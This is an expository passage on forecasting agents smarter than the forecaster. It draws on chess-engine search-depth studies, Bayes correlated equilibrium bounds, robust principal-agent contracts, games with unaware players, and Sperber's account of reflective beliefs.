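P(win) = Σ P(move 1) × P(move 2 | position 2) × P(move 3 | position 3) × …

If Bob gives Deep Blue and RandomBlue the same probabilities in every position, and plays the same way against both, the two sums are equal, which implies that both are equally likely to beat him. He would then have to change his forecast of either the moves or the result. But he can't calculate the sum, which would have about 10^104 terms with 20 legal moves on each of 80 turns. His 0.91 for Deep Blue comes from its rating, and he has no practical way to check it against his forecasts of its moves.

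This argument depends on chess having no hidden information. In the door example, Alice has seen where the prize is, so Bob gives a probability of 0.6 to her opening door 1 and 0.4 to her opening door 2, and he is certain that she will find it. Someone who chose a door at random with the same probabilities would find the prize only 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Bob's forecasts of the action are the same in both cases, but his forecasts of the result differ because Alice's choice depends on where the prize is and the random choice does not. His credences are still coherent. In chess, Bob can see the whole board, but he cannot calculate which move is best, so for him the best move is like the location of the prize.

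One commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* objected that a predictable result does not imply intelligence. Nobody can calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and gravity is not intelligent. Another commenter replied that someone who knew the probability of every bounce could work out that the ball would reach the hole. Predicting that Kasparov will win, the commenter said, takes more than the probability of each of his moves, because it also requires knowing that he is trying to win. This reply is good for a forecaster with limited computation, but with unlimited computation the move probabilities would be enough to predict Kasparov's win too.

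### What a surprising move means

When Deep Blue makes a move that Bob thought unlikely, he should expect to do worse than before, but if RandomBlue makes the same move, he should expect to do better. Arbital attributes the difference to how each player chooses its moves. Deep Blue plays a move because it estimates that move to be better than every alternative. The move Bob expected may be worse than he thought, but the surprising move also had to beat all the others, so it is probably much better than it looked to him. RandomBlue picks its move by lottery, so Bob has no reason to revise his low opinion of the move.

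Suppose Deep Blue could sacrifice its queen, and Bob thinks there is a 4 per cent chance that the sacrifice works. He expects Deep Blue to play it 90 per cent of the time if it works and 0.1 per cent of the time if it does not. His probability that Deep Blue will play it is therefore 0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.001, or about 0.037. If Deep Blue does play it, his credence that it works rises to 0.036/0.037, or about 0.97. RandomBlue would also play it about 3.7 per cent of the time, but his credence would stay at 0.04, because RandomBlue picks its moves by lottery whether or not they work.

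If Bob does not know which of them he is playing, he cannot work it out from the moves alone, because he gave each move the same probability for both opponents. He has to see the result of the game. If he thinks RandomBlue would beat him 5 per cent of the time and Deep Blue about 90 per cent, losing one game multiplies the odds that he was playing Deep Blue by about 18.

A surprising move is sometimes a sign that the stronger player is in trouble. Deep Blue may play a strange move because every natural move loses and Bob has not noticed. He should allow for this if the position already looked difficult for Deep Blue.

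*Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess* (2024) found that moves people call brilliant tend to look bad at first. An engine that had searched only 10 positions gave them a low chance of winning, and its estimate rose as it searched more. A version of the engine that plays at a human level gave very low estimates at first, and they stayed lower even after a longer search. This fits Arbital's explanation, but people rarely call a move brilliant if it fails, so Bob can't use the result to estimate how often a surprising move turns out to be good.

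### How well a shallower search predicts a deeper one

Chess programs let researchers measure how well a weaker reasoner predicts a stronger one. Programmers measure search depth in plies, where one ply is a single turn by one player. The same program can stand for Bob when it searches to 13 plies and for Alice when it searches to 14.

Heinz (1998) tested this by repeating Hyatt and Newborn's 1997 experiment with the program Crafty, using his own program, DarkThought. *Experimental Results* (1999) reports that DarkThought searched 343 positions to a depth of 14 plies, and that Heinz recorded each time an extra ply changed its preferred move. At depths of 11 to 14 plies, this happened in about 16 per cent of searches on average, so the shallower search predicted the deeper one's choice about 84 per cent of the time. If that rate applied independently to every move, the shallower search would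 predict all 40 moves of a game only about once in 1,000 games. Heinz also found that 30 to 50 per cent of the new choices were moves the program had not preferred at any shallower depth.

Researchers disagree about whether this gap closes as both searches get deeper. Hyatt, in *Ponder hit rate of the "Litos" to Rybka 3/4*, a forum discussion, said that Crafty changed its best move about 15 per cent of the time at every depth he tested. Schröder (2002), in *The law of diminishing returns*, reported that his program Rebel did so less than 2 per cent of the time from 16 plies on. Steenhuisen (2005) searched to 20 plies with Crafty and found that the chance of a new best move fell exponentially with depth, and fell faster in positions near the end of the game. His result is probably the better guide, because he used the same program as Hyatt and searched further. It implies that a modeller who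 already searches deeply loses less by being one ply behind.

These figures overstate how well Bob can predict, because the shallower search shares the deeper one's methods and evaluation of positions. But wrong guesses about moves often matter little for the result. *Thinking About Chess Engine Search Depth* (2023), a blog post, compared Stockfish's choices at different depths in nine positions. In seven, Stockfish had already found its depth-50 move at a much lower depth, and in the other two its choices at lower depths scored nearly as well. Nine positions are far too few to give a reliable rate.

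A shallow search can be badly wrong about who is winning, though. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) studied a chess variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. At depth 10, Stockfish gave the most favourable starting position an advantage of 5.89 pawns. By depth 15 the top evaluations had fallen to about 1.16, and by depth 20 none of the original top three remained there. Statistics for the starting positions as a whole were much more stable. Selecting the most extreme evaluations also selects the largest errors, so Bob should be especially suspicious when a position looks overwhelmingly one-sided to him.

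He should also consider who is playing. *depth of satisficing* (2015) plots players' scores against an engine's evaluation of their positions. The curve shifts strongly when one player is rated much higher than the other, so Deep Blue may still be the favourite against Bob even if it is slightly behind.

An agent's exact moves can also be hard to predict for a modeller stronger than the agent. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) tested Stockfish at search depths from 1 to 15. These versions matched human players' moves only 33 to 41 per cent of the time, and the depth-1 version matched more moves than the depth-5 version. To predict a person's exact moves, a modeller has to know which mistakes that person makes, as well as which moves are good.

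### Judging players who are stronger than the judge

Bob can judge a chess player's ability by their rating, but most agents don't have one. He might judge Alice's ability by her past decisions, but his own judgment is worse than hers. Guid and Bratko (2006), in *Computers choose*, faced this problem when they used the chess program Crafty to compare 14 world champions, many of them stronger than Crafty. They had it search 12 plies ahead in more than 37,000 positions from championship matches, and measured how much worse Crafty rated each champion's moves than its own preferred moves. José Raúl Capablanca had the smallest average difference. When they estimated how the champions would have done in equally complex positions, Vladimir Kramnik came first.

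Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, objected that this method measured how closely each champion played like Crafty. By the same method, Crafty would be the best player, and programs that could easily beat it would rank lower. He cited a bishop move by Kasparov against Nigel Short in 2001, which Riis considered crushing and possibly the only way to win. Searching 12 plies deep, Crafty did not include the move among its 20 best and rated it more than two pawns worse than its own choice.

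Other readers objected that Crafty was too weak to judge stronger players. Guid and Bratko, writing independently of Riis, answered these readers with a simple model. Suppose a player finds the best move with probability p, the computer finds it with probability c, and there are n inferior moves, which each of them is equally likely to choose by mistake. The computer gives the player credit when they agree, which happens with probability

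p′ = p × c + (1 − p) × (1 − c) / n.

If c is 0.7 and n is 10, players who find the best move 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time get credit for 63.3, 56.6 and 49.9 per cent of their moves. These percentages are too low, but they still rank the players correctly. The formula preserves the order whenever c is greater than 1/(n + 1), so with 10 inferior moves the computer only needs to do better than choosing at random, which would be right one time in 11.

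This assumes that the player and the computer make their mistakes independently, and Riis's objection is really about that assumption. Suppose the computer finds the best move in 70 per cent of positions, and two players each find it in 95 per cent of those. In the remaining positions, one player finds the best move 90 per cent of the time and never makes the computer's mistake. The other finds it 50 per cent of the time and makes the computer's mistake 40 per cent of the time. The first player finds the best move in 93.5 per cent of all positions and the second in 81.5 per cent. Scored by agreement with the computer, however, they get 66.5 and 78.5 per cent, so the weaker player ranks higher because they make some of the same mistakes as the computer.

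Guid and Bratko tested how much this matters in practice by varying the chess program that judged the players and the depth of its search. *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* describes two later studies, one with Aritz Pérez. Crafty ranked Capablanca ahead of Max Euwe, and Euwe ahead of Wilhelm Steinitz, at every depth from 2 to 12 plies. Three stronger programs put them in the same order at every depth tested. Closer comparisons were less stable. Crafty ranked Anatoly Karpov above Kasparov at all depths, while the strongest program, Rybka 3, ranked Kasparov higher. Bobby Fischer also did much better under Rybka 3 than under Crafty.

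These results are good evidence that a weak judge can detect large differences in skill among much stronger players. They do not fully answer Riis, who had predicted that stronger engines would also favour safe positional players like Capablanca. He also argued that in a drawn position, every move that keeps the draw is equally good against perfect play, so the best choice depends on which mistakes the opponent is likely to make. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) supports this. It reports positions that engines assess as equal but where one side reproducibly does much better in human games.

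Bob mainly needs to know whether these scores predict results. Peter Ballard, a reader who responded to the 2006 study, asked how often the loser of a match had the better score. He pointed out that Capablanca lost a long match to Alexander Alekhine in 1927. Kramnik had the lower average loss in his 2006 match against Veselin Topalov (0.122 pawns a move against 0.133) and won, but one match is weak evidence.

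### What Bob needs to know about the agent

Yudkowsky says the airport passenger has to believe that the friend driving him wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city well enough. The passenger does not need to know anything about the city himself.

A mistake about the goal is especially damaging, because a capable agent with the opposite goal will reliably produce the opposite result. Suppose the driver can bring about whichever result she wants 98 per cent of the time, and Bob is 95 per cent sure that she wants him to catch his flight. His chance of catching it is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 93 per cent. Even if she were a perfect driver, it would rise only to 95 per cent, because he can't be more confident of the result than he is of her goal.

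Bob can sometimes recognize an agent's ability without knowing its goal. Arbital gives the example of people finding a well-designed alien machine. They could guess that its superconducting cables carry electrical power efficiently, and infer that its makers were highly intelligent, without knowing what the power was for. But they could predict little from this about what the machine would eventually do.

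Bob's prediction also depends on Alice having enough control over the situation. Another commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* compared the driver to a thermostat set to 20°C. Nobody can predict exactly when it will switch the heating on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The temperature is easy to predict, though, because the thermostat counteracts whatever would change it. Bob can likewise predict the result without knowing the circumstances, but his forecast will fail if Alice lacks enough control, just as a thermostat can't keep a room at 20°C if the boiler is broken.

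In chess, a player's control is limited by the opponent and the rules. Acher and Esnault counted about 120,000 games in which White was rated above 2600. White won more than 55,000 of them and drew 50,000. Riis expected that future engines might be so strong that essentially all their games would be draws. Bob could then predict the result easily, but not by assuming that the stronger engine would win.

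### Side effects

Even a correct forecast of the result covers only what Alice is trying to achieve. Bob may be sure that Deep Blue will win but not know whether the queens will still be on the board at the end. Similarly, the passenger may be sure of reaching the airport but not know whether the car will pass a particular school. If the driver cares only about arriving on time, the passenger cannot infer this directly from her goal.

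Some routes can be more likely than others even though she is indifferent to whether she passes the school. Suppose three of eight routes pass it. If all eight take the same time and she picks one at random, the chance that she passes the school is 3/8. But if one of those three is a minute faster than the other seven and she always takes the fastest route, she will certainly pass it. Bob is therefore uncertain about the side effect because he doesn't know which route is fastest, as she does.

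Making Alice more capable does not solve the problem of predicting side effects, and may make it worse. An ordinary driver uses roads that Bob has at least heard of, so Bob can estimate the side effects from what usually happens. A more capable agent may use a method he has never considered. An eleventh-century householder who could not understand an air conditioner might reasonably trust its maker to cool his house, but he would have no reason to expect the machine to blow hot air onto his neighbour.

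If Bob learns that Alice also wants to avoid a particular side effect, he can include that in her goal and predict that she will probably avoid it. This works only for side effects he has thought of. The householder understood only one way of cooling a house, which used river water. He could therefore ask the maker not to flood the cellar, but he would not think to ask about the hot air.

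## Bounds that hold whatever the agent knows or can do

So far, Bob's forecasts have depended on an estimate of how much Alice knows or how skilled she is. Economists often have neither estimate for the people they study. Bergemann and Morris (2013), in *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information*, point out that researchers may be unable to observe people's information, even though behavior is very sensitive to it. They therefore work out everything that could happen under any information at all. This gives Bob a range of forecasts whose limits he can find without knowing what Alice might have learned.

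### The obedience condition

Bergemann and Morris study games with many players, but their method also works for a single decision-maker. Bob lists the possible states of the world, with his credence P(s) in each state s, and the actions Alice can take. He then considers every joint probability distribution π(a, s) over actions and states. If Alice chooses well, two conditions rule out most of these distributions.

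One condition is that the distribution must agree with Bob's credences about the world. For every state s,

Σ_a π(a, s) = P(s).

The other is the obedience condition, which requires each action Alice takes to be best for her, given what her taking it reveals about her information. For every action a and every alternative b,

Σ_s π(a, s) × u(a, s) ≥ Σ_s π(a, s) × u(b, s).

The left-hand side is what Alice gets from the cases in which she takes a. The right-hand side is what she would have got from the same cases by taking b instead. If the right-hand side were larger, she could do better by switching to b whenever she was about to take a. She would need no further information, because she knows what she is about to do.

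Economists call a distribution that meets both conditions a Bayes correlated equilibrium. Bergemann and Morris show that these are exactly the distributions that some information could produce. The proof is short when there is only one decision-maker. Suppose Alice sees some evidence and takes the best action given that evidence. She may take the same action after several different pieces of evidence. The action was at least as good as any alternative b after each of them, so it was also at least as good on average, and the resulting distribution meets the obedience condition. Conversely, suppose a distribution π meets both conditions, and Alice's only evidence is a note naming an action, drawn with the probabilities in π. The obedience condition means she can do no better than follow the note, so this evidence produces π.

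Bob therefore doesn't need to list what Alice might have learned, which the patient could not do for his surgeon. He still has to list the states, the actions and what each combination is worth to Alice.

### Bounds in the door example

In the door example, Alice can take a safe payment of 0.7 or open one of two doors to look for a prize worth 1. Bob thinks the prize is behind door 1 with probability 0.6 and door 2 with probability 0.4. Suppose all Bob believes about her knowledge is that she started with his credences and has correctly updated on any further evidence.

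Let x be the probability that Alice opens door 1 and finds the prize, and y the probability that she opens it and finds nothing. She could have taken 0.7 in all of these cases, so the obedience condition requires

x ≥ 0.7 × (x + y).

So when she opens door 1, the prize is there at least 70 per cent of the time. The same argument applies to door 2.

It also limits how often she can open each door. She cannot find the prize behind door 1 more often than it is there, so x is at most 0.6. Then 0.7 × (x + y) is also at most 0.6, so her probability of opening door 1 is at most 0.6/0.7, or 0.857. The limit for door 2 is 0.4/0.7, or 0.571. Alice could reach the limit for door 1 if her evidence always pointed to door 1 when the prize was there, and 64 per cent of the time when the prize was behind door 2. Her credence in door 1 would then be 0.7 whenever the evidence pointed to it, which is just enough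 for her to open it.

There is no such limit on the safe option. Alice always takes it if she knows only what Bob knows, and never takes it if she has seen the prize. Her probability of taking it can therefore be anything between 0 and 1, depending on how likely each case is.

Alice's expected payoff has much narrower limits. By the obedience condition, every action she takes is worth at least 0.7 on average when she takes it, so her expected payoff is at least 0.7. It is at most 1, because nothing on offer is worth more. So Bob can be sure that Alice will do at least as well on average as he would, but he has no idea whether she will take the safe payment. This is Vingean uncertainty again, but here Bob derives it from his assumptions, without a rating or a past record.

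However, the narrow limits apply only to how well Alice does by her own goals. The probability that she ends up with the prize can be anything from 0 to 1, because she leaves it behind whenever she takes the safe payment. The limits on her payoff therefore do not help Bob if he owns the prize and wants to know whether it will still be there tomorrow.

The limits on her actions don't help Bob much with forecasting either. Alice could meet both conditions by choosing each of the three options a third of the time. If she does, any forecast other than a third for each option has an expected score below −1.58 (using base-2 logarithms). A forecast of a third for each scores −1.58 whatever she does, so no other forecast has a better guaranteed score. But Bob could have made that forecast knowing only that there were three options.

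Bounds on actions can be much more useful when the action changes smoothly with what Alice believes. Bergemann and Morris study agents whose best action is a linear function of their estimate of an unknown quantity. Suppose Alice runs a bakery and bakes as many loaves as she expects to sell, and Bob's credences about demand are normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. Bob's expectation of the number she will bake is exactly 100, whatever she knows, because his expectation of her estimate equals his own estimate. The standard deviation of that number is 20 multiplied by the correlation between her baking and actual demand, so it lies between 0 and 20.

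### Using what Bob knows about her information

Bob can narrow the bounds if he knows even some of the information Alice has. As *Testing Information Ordering for Strategic Agents* (2024) explains, an analyst can choose a baseline for people's information and assume only that their true information is at least as good. Bob then applies the obedience condition separately to each piece of information Alice might have received under the baseline.

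Suppose Bob knows that Alice has a tip that is right 70 per cent of the time, and that she may have other evidence too. The tip names door 1 with probability 0.54, which includes 0.12 for cases where the prize is behind door 2. Alice takes the safe option only if her credence in door 1 is at most 0.7, so when she takes it after a tip for door 1, the prize must be behind door 2 at least 30 per cent of the time. The probability that the tip names door 1 and she takes the safe option is therefore at most 0.12/0.3, or 0.40. The tip names door 2 with probability 0.46, and she might always take the safe option then, so the total probability that she takes it is at most 0.40 + 0.46, or 0.86.

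| What Alice knows at least | Safe option, at most | Door 1, at most | Door 2, at most | Expected payoff, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What Bob knows | 1 | 0.857 | 0.571 | 0.7 |
| A tip that is right 70% of the time | 0.86 | 0.797 | 0.571 | 0.742 |
| A tip that is right 80% of the time | 0.667 | 0.731 | 0.554 | 0.8 |
| Where the prize is | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

If Alice had only the 80 per cent tip, she would never take the safe option. If she may also have other evidence, she might take the safe option two-thirds of the time, because that evidence could make her slightly less confident in the door the tip named. Knowing the minimum Alice knows is therefore much less useful for predicting her action than knowing exactly what she knows.

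*Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) gives an example in which the bounds rule out a natural prediction. A bank is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. A depositor who leaves her money in gains 0.9 if the bank is solvent and loses 1 if it is not, while withdrawing is worth 0 either way. She cannot always leave her money in, because she would lose 0.05 on average. The obedience condition requires her to withdraw at least 10 per cent of the time when the bank is insolvent. If she also has a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time, this minimum rises to 43 per cent.

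In that example, a regulator wants to prevent withdrawals and can design stress tests to influence what the depositor learns. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) emphasizes that the same mathematics is also useful when nobody controls the information. To find the upper limit for the safe option, Bob can imagine someone choosing Alice's evidence so that she takes that option as often as possible. The calculation is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve routinely. The door example has only six unknown probabilities, one for each combination of three actions and two states. Economists also use the method on real markets. For example, *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (2017) applies it to auctions in which the researcher does not know what the bidders know.

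### Options that Bob has not thought of

All of this assumes that Bob can list every option Alice has. If she might have others, some of the bounds still hold. She will open door 1 only if she prefers it to the safe payment, so when she does open it, the prize will be there at least 70 per cent of the time, and her probability of opening it is at most 0.857. Her expected payoff is still at least 0.7, but it could now be more than 1. Bob cannot rule out that she will choose none of the three options he knows about.

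Bob usually cares how Alice's choice affects him as well as her. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, shows how an employer can get a guarantee about his own payoff without knowing what a worker is able to do. Suppose Bob hires Alice and pays her 40 per cent of the value of her output. He knows one method she could use, which produces output worth 100 on average and costs her 16 in effort. He does not know what other methods she has, and he will see only her output.

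The known method would give Alice 0.4 × 100 − 16 = 24. She will use another method only if it is worth at least as much to her. If that method has expected output Y and costs her c, then

0.4 × Y − c ≥ 24.

The cost of effort cannot be negative, so 0.4 × Y must be at least 24, and Y must be at least 60. Bob keeps 60 per cent of the output, so he can expect at least 36 whatever method Alice uses. This relies on Demski's assumption that Alice's choice will serve her goals at least as well as the best plan Bob can think of. Paying her a share lets Bob turn that assumption into a prediction about his own income.

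Bob cannot raise his guarantee above 36 without learning more, because Alice might have an effortless method that produces slightly more than 60. She would prefer it to the known method, and Bob would then keep about 36 instead of 60. Carroll shows that the guarantee would be no better if Bob knew he had missed at most one method.

The guarantee does depend on the share. If Alice gets a share α, the same steps show that her expected output is at least 100 − 16/α, so Bob can expect at least

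(1 − α) × (100 − 16/α).

Bob's guaranteed income is highest when Alice's share, α, is √(16/100), or 40 per cent, which guarantees him (√100 − √16)², or 36. If her share is 20 per cent, he is sure of an output of only 20 and an income of 16. A share of 80 per cent guarantees an output of 80, but he keeps only a fifth of it, so his guaranteed income is again 16. If he mainly wants Alice's output to be predictable, he should pay her more than 40 per cent.

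Carroll's main result is that no other payment rule guarantees Bob more than the best fixed share. Suppose the known method always produces exactly 100, and Bob instead offers a bonus of 40 for any output of at least 50. Alice would again get 24 from the known method, but she would prefer an effortless method that produced 50 slightly more than 60 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise. Expected output would be about 30, and Bob would keep only about 6 after paying her. Bob knows only that Alice will make at least a certain amount, and a fixed share ensures that he makes a proportionate amount. Kambhampati (2022) later showed in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* that Bob can get a strictly better guarantee by choosing at random between different shares, so 36 is the best guarantee only among payment rules without a lottery.

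Bob can also improve the guarantee if he knows a minimum cost for each level of output, a case to which Carroll extends the result. If every unit costs Alice at least 0.1, for example, a new method must satisfy 0.4 × Y − 0.1 × Y ≥ 24. Her expected output is then at least 80, and Bob keeps at least 48, even though he still does not know how she will produce it.

The guarantee fails if Alice can benefit in ways that Bob has not allowed for. Carroll warns that his model does not suit cases where the worker might steal the output. If Alice could get a private benefit of 30 from something that produced nothing for Bob, she would choose it over the 24 she gets from the known method. The guarantee also requires Alice and Bob to agree about the risks of each method. If Alice thinks an effortless method will produce 70 on average when it will really produce 10, she will use it and Bob will keep 6.

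### Virtual moves

*Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) suggests a way for a player to include in his model an option he cannot describe. In one of the paper's games, Bob moves first. He can stop, which gives him and Alice 1 each, or he can let Alice move. He knows of only one move she could make, which would give her 2 and him 0, so he stops. But she has another move, which would give her 3 and him 2. If Bob had known about it, he would have let her move, because he would have predicted that she would choose it.

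Suppose Bob suspects that Alice has a move he doesn't know about. Halpern and Rêgo let him add a "virtual move" to his model and write down the payoffs he thinks would follow. They compare this to a chess program, which searches to a certain depth and then estimates how good the position is. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) notes that the idea matters even more if we count a player as unaware of anything they cannot compute.

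Bob's prediction depends entirely on the payoffs he writes down. If he thinks the virtual move is worth more than 2 to Alice, he will predict that she uses it. He will then let her move only if he thinks the virtual move is worth more than 1 to him. Halpern and Rêgo treat these payoffs as Bob's beliefs and give no method for arriving at them. They accept that Alice may have no extra move, and that if she has one, Bob's view of what would follow may bear no relation to the real game. They prove that every game of this type has an equilibrium, but the proof works for any payoffs Bob chooses, so it is no evidence that he has chosen well.

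Feinberg calculates payoffs by assuming that players someone is unaware of will take a default action. Halpern and Rêgo object that it is not clear what the default should be. It is equally unclear what payoffs Bob should give a virtual move.

A predictor can sometimes base his estimates on experience, as when he uses Deep Blue's rating. But Halpern and Rêgo also give the example of a country that may seek peace because it believes its enemy has a technology the country cannot conceive of. The country has no record of what this technology does, so it has to guess how much damage the technology could do.

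Bob can avoid some of the guesswork by using a bound. Alice already has a move worth 2 to her, so if she chooses one he doesn't know about, it must be worth at least 2 to her. He can't infer anything about what it is worth to him, because his payoffs in this game have no fixed connection with hers. Carroll's employer has a guarantee only because he created such a connection by paying Alice a share.

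### Wrong goals and imperfect choices

The bounds are reliable only if Bob knows fairly exactly what Alice wants. Suppose the safe payment is worth only 0.5 to her, perhaps because she enjoys the gamble, and she knows no more than Bob. She will always open door 1, although Bob calculated a probability of at most 0.857. If he knows only that the payment is worth somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7 to her, he has to allow for this case, so he can't set an upper limit below 1 on the probability that she opens door 1.

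The bounds also fail if Alice misjudges her evidence. Suppose she becomes 90 per cent sure of door 1 for no good reason. She will always open it, but the prize will be there only 60 per cent of the time. Her choices are then worth 0.6 on average, which is less than the safe payment.

Bob can allow for small mistakes by relaxing the obedience condition. *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* (2024) uses a version in which people's choices are almost always close to the best available. If each of Alice's choices can be worth up to 0.05 less than the best alternative, the prize will be behind the door she opens at least 65 per cent of the time, and the upper limit for door 1 rises from 0.857 to 0.6/0.65, or 0.923. If her choices can fall short by 0.1, the limit rises to 1 and no longer rules anything out. The condition is even looser if the allowance applies to her average loss over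 all her choices. With an average allowance of 0.05, she could spend 5 per cent of her choices on doors that were certain to be empty.

*Coarse Revenue Guarantee in First Price Auction and Beyond* (2026) uses a weaker condition, which requires only that nobody could do better on average by always taking the same action. Alice could always take the safe payment, so her expected payoff must still be at least 0.7, but the limits on her actions are looser. She can find the prize behind door 1 at most 60 per cent of the time, so she must get the other 0.1 from another action. She can open door 1 most often if she gets it by opening door 2 in a tenth of all cases, always when the prize is there. That lets her open door 1 up to 90 per cent of the time, and by the same reasoning she can open door 2 up to 70 per cent of the time. Bob can no longer assume that the prize is probably behind whichever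 door she opens, since she might sometimes open one that her own evidence shows to be empty.

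## Adding fragments of the agent's theory to your own model

Bob sometimes knows a few of Alice's beliefs, even when he can't list everything she might have learned. The patient has overheard the word "dissection", for example, and a physics student may have read one page of a great physicist's notes. A commenter replying to Demski proposed a two-part strategy for using such fragments. Bob keeps a model of Alice's beliefs that contains only the ones he knows about, and uses it to predict what she does in closely related domains. For anything those beliefs don't directly imply, he uses his own model of the world to work out what would achieve her goals.

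The commenter accepted that Bob can use his own beliefs in place of Alice's when the beliefs are isolated, but thought this made less sense for whole worldviews. Bob may know many facts about what Alice believes without being able to combine them into a coherent view or see how they fit with his own beliefs.

### The physicist, the mechanic and the whiteboard

Demski at first thought the proposal was about cases where Alice lacks some of Bob's information, since a separate model of her beliefs adds nothing if she knows strictly more than Bob.

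The commenter replied that Alice did know more in the cases in question, and gave the example of the mediocre physicist. Bob is the physicist, and Alice has just invented general relativity, the theory of gravity that replaced Newton's. The commenter said Bob should keep using Newtonian physics to predict physical events, even when the calculations need assumptions that contradict Alice's known belief that time and space are relative. These calculations also affect his predictions of Alice.

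Demski answered that Bob still needs no special rule. Bob trusts Alice, so he also believes that time and space are relative, even though he does not know what the sentence means. The best he can do is still to predict her from his own beliefs.

Demski compared this to watching a car mechanic. You expect the mechanic to open the bonnet, get under the car and pick up a wrench, but you can't tell which actions a particular fault calls for. You yourself believe that repairs often need wrenches, so you don't need to put that in a separate and possibly incoherent list of things mechanics believe. The belief is too vague to let you reproduce what the mechanic does, but Demski saw no problem in this, because you don't know enough about cars. He also doubted that a separate list would save a limited reasoner any computation.

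Bob might want to keep his main model of the world free of contradictions and apply the little he knows of Alice's physics as a patch. Demski thought this version of the proposal was reasonable as long as the model and the patch together still count as Bob's beliefs, since a limited reasoner's beliefs do not have to form one coherent model.

Demski then considered a harder case, in which Alice often starts writing unfamiliar mathematics on a whiteboard when she says something is relative. Bob can't interpret any of it as claims about the world, or even divide it into equations, so he has no sentence to accept on her authority. He can only notice habits, such as that she seems to write the letter beta a lot. Demski conceded that Bob's best model of Alice here doesn't seem to follow from his best model of what to do, and ended the comment unsure.

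Another commenter doubted that the physicist had to contradict Alice at all. If Bob found a page of her notebook where she had written that time and space were relative, he could conclude that Newtonian physics is only an approximation. He could then use past experience or new experiments to put an upper limit on its error, and keep using it.

### When the two strategies predict different things

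Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate the kinds of belief in these examples. When Bob understands and shares Alice's belief, such as that the shop closes at five, the two strategies give the same forecast. At ten to five, he expects her to hurry, whether he looks up the closing time in his list of her beliefs or in his own model. A separate list helps only if Bob knows something that Alice does not, such as that the shop has closed early.

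Bob accepts the sentence "Time and space are relative" but can't reason with it. Wherever he stores it, it changes none of his forecasts of physical events, and he still uses Newtonian physics under both strategies. The few things he can infer from the sentence are also the same under both. For instance, he predicts that Alice would mark it as true in an exam.

In practice, though, where a limited reasoner records a sentence can affect what he predicts. If Bob adds the sentence to his own model, he may stop trusting useful Newtonian calculations. If he leaves it out because it contradicts Newton, he will ignore it in the few cases where it would have helped. Keeping a separate list can prevent both mistakes, so Bob has a practical reason to keep one even if Demski is right that all of it counts as Bob's beliefs.

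The whiteboard is the only one of these examples in which the forecasts must differ. Suppose Bob has heard Alice call something relative 20 times, and 18 of those times she then wrote mathematics. The rule Dawes used for projection, (k + 1)/(n + 2), gives a probability of 19/22, or 0.86, that she will do so next time. If Bob instead asks what would help her, he sees no use in the symbols and might say 0.05. When she starts writing, the first forecast has a base-2 log score of −0.21 and the second −4.32. The two-part strategy, as the commenter stated it, doesn't produce the better forecast either, because it starts from things Bob knows Alice believes. Here he knows only her habits, so he has to add those to the list.

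To tell whether he has learned a fact about the world or only a habit, Bob can ask whether he would act on it himself. He would look for a wrench if he had to repair the car, but he wouldn't start by writing betas if he had to solve Alice's physics problem. He can also adjust his prediction about the wrench when the mechanic's goal changes, and won't expect one if the owner has only asked for a wash. But he doesn't know what the betas are for, so he can't tell when Alice would stop writing them.

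### Believing a sentence without understanding it

Demski's reply depends on Bob being able to believe something he doesn't understand. Demski noticed this, but said the objection would bring in complications nobody knows how to handle. Bayesian theory has no account of what a definition is, so it cannot distinguish believing X without knowing what X means from simply believing X.

*Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs* (Sperber, 1997) gives a psychological account of the difference. An intuitive belief is part of a mental database, and people use it freely as a premise. For example, someone who hears the doorbell intuitively believes that someone is at the door. A reflective belief is embedded in another belief that gives a reason to accept it, such as "my teacher, who knows about these things, said that …". The person accepts the embedded sentence but does not automatically reason from it.

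One of Sperber's examples is a girl whose science teacher says that there are millions of suns in the universe. Until then, she understood "Sun" as the name of a single object. She trusts the teacher and will repeat the sentence, and she can infer that there are millions of things like the Sun. But she doesn't know what makes something *a* sun, so she can't yet store the teacher's claim as an intuitive belief. A boy at Sunday school understands even less when he hears that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one. He knows all the words but has only the vaguest idea of what the sentence means.

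Sperber considers the objection that people extract such sentences from their context immediately. If a railway employee tells you that the last train leaves at 11:45, you soon just believe that it does. Sperber accepts this for ordinary sentences like that one. He had earlier argued that it doesn't extend to half-understood sentences, because reasoning freely from them would be dangerous. Contradictions could arise without anyone noticing. By 1997 he no longer thought this argument conclusive, since the mind might be badly designed.

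Sperber therefore added an argument about the limits of people's concepts. He wrote that people can take concepts they lack and "think about them without being able to think with them". They can mentally quote someone else's word for such a concept and believe that a sentence containing the word is true. But they cannot restate the sentence in their own concepts, so they have nothing to put in the database.

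On this account, Demski and the commenter are both partly right. Bob believes that time and space are relative, as Demski said, but he can't freely use that belief as a premise, which the own-model strategy would require him to do. The physicist is closer to the girl than to the boy, because "relative" at least seems to deny something that Newton assumed. He can therefore infer that Newtonian physics is not exactly right, which was the other commenter's starting point.

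Sperber also describes a way to reason with an embedded belief without adopting it. Suppose Mary knows that Peter thinks the Earth is flat. She can temporarily take "the Earth is flat" out of its context, combine it with the premise that flat things are not spherical, and conclude that the Earth is not spherical. She then puts the conclusion back in context, as a prediction about what Peter believes. Bob can treat a fragment of Alice's theory in the same way, by working out what it implies for her actions and keeping it out of his other calculations.

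A predictor may not be able to infer much from a fragment he only half understands. *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing* suggests that people who half-understand a belief have only limited commitments to what it presupposes and entails. Its example is a man who knows little economics and believes that a budget deficit is bad. He could predict that a finance minister will want to reduce the deficit, but probably not which taxes she will raise.

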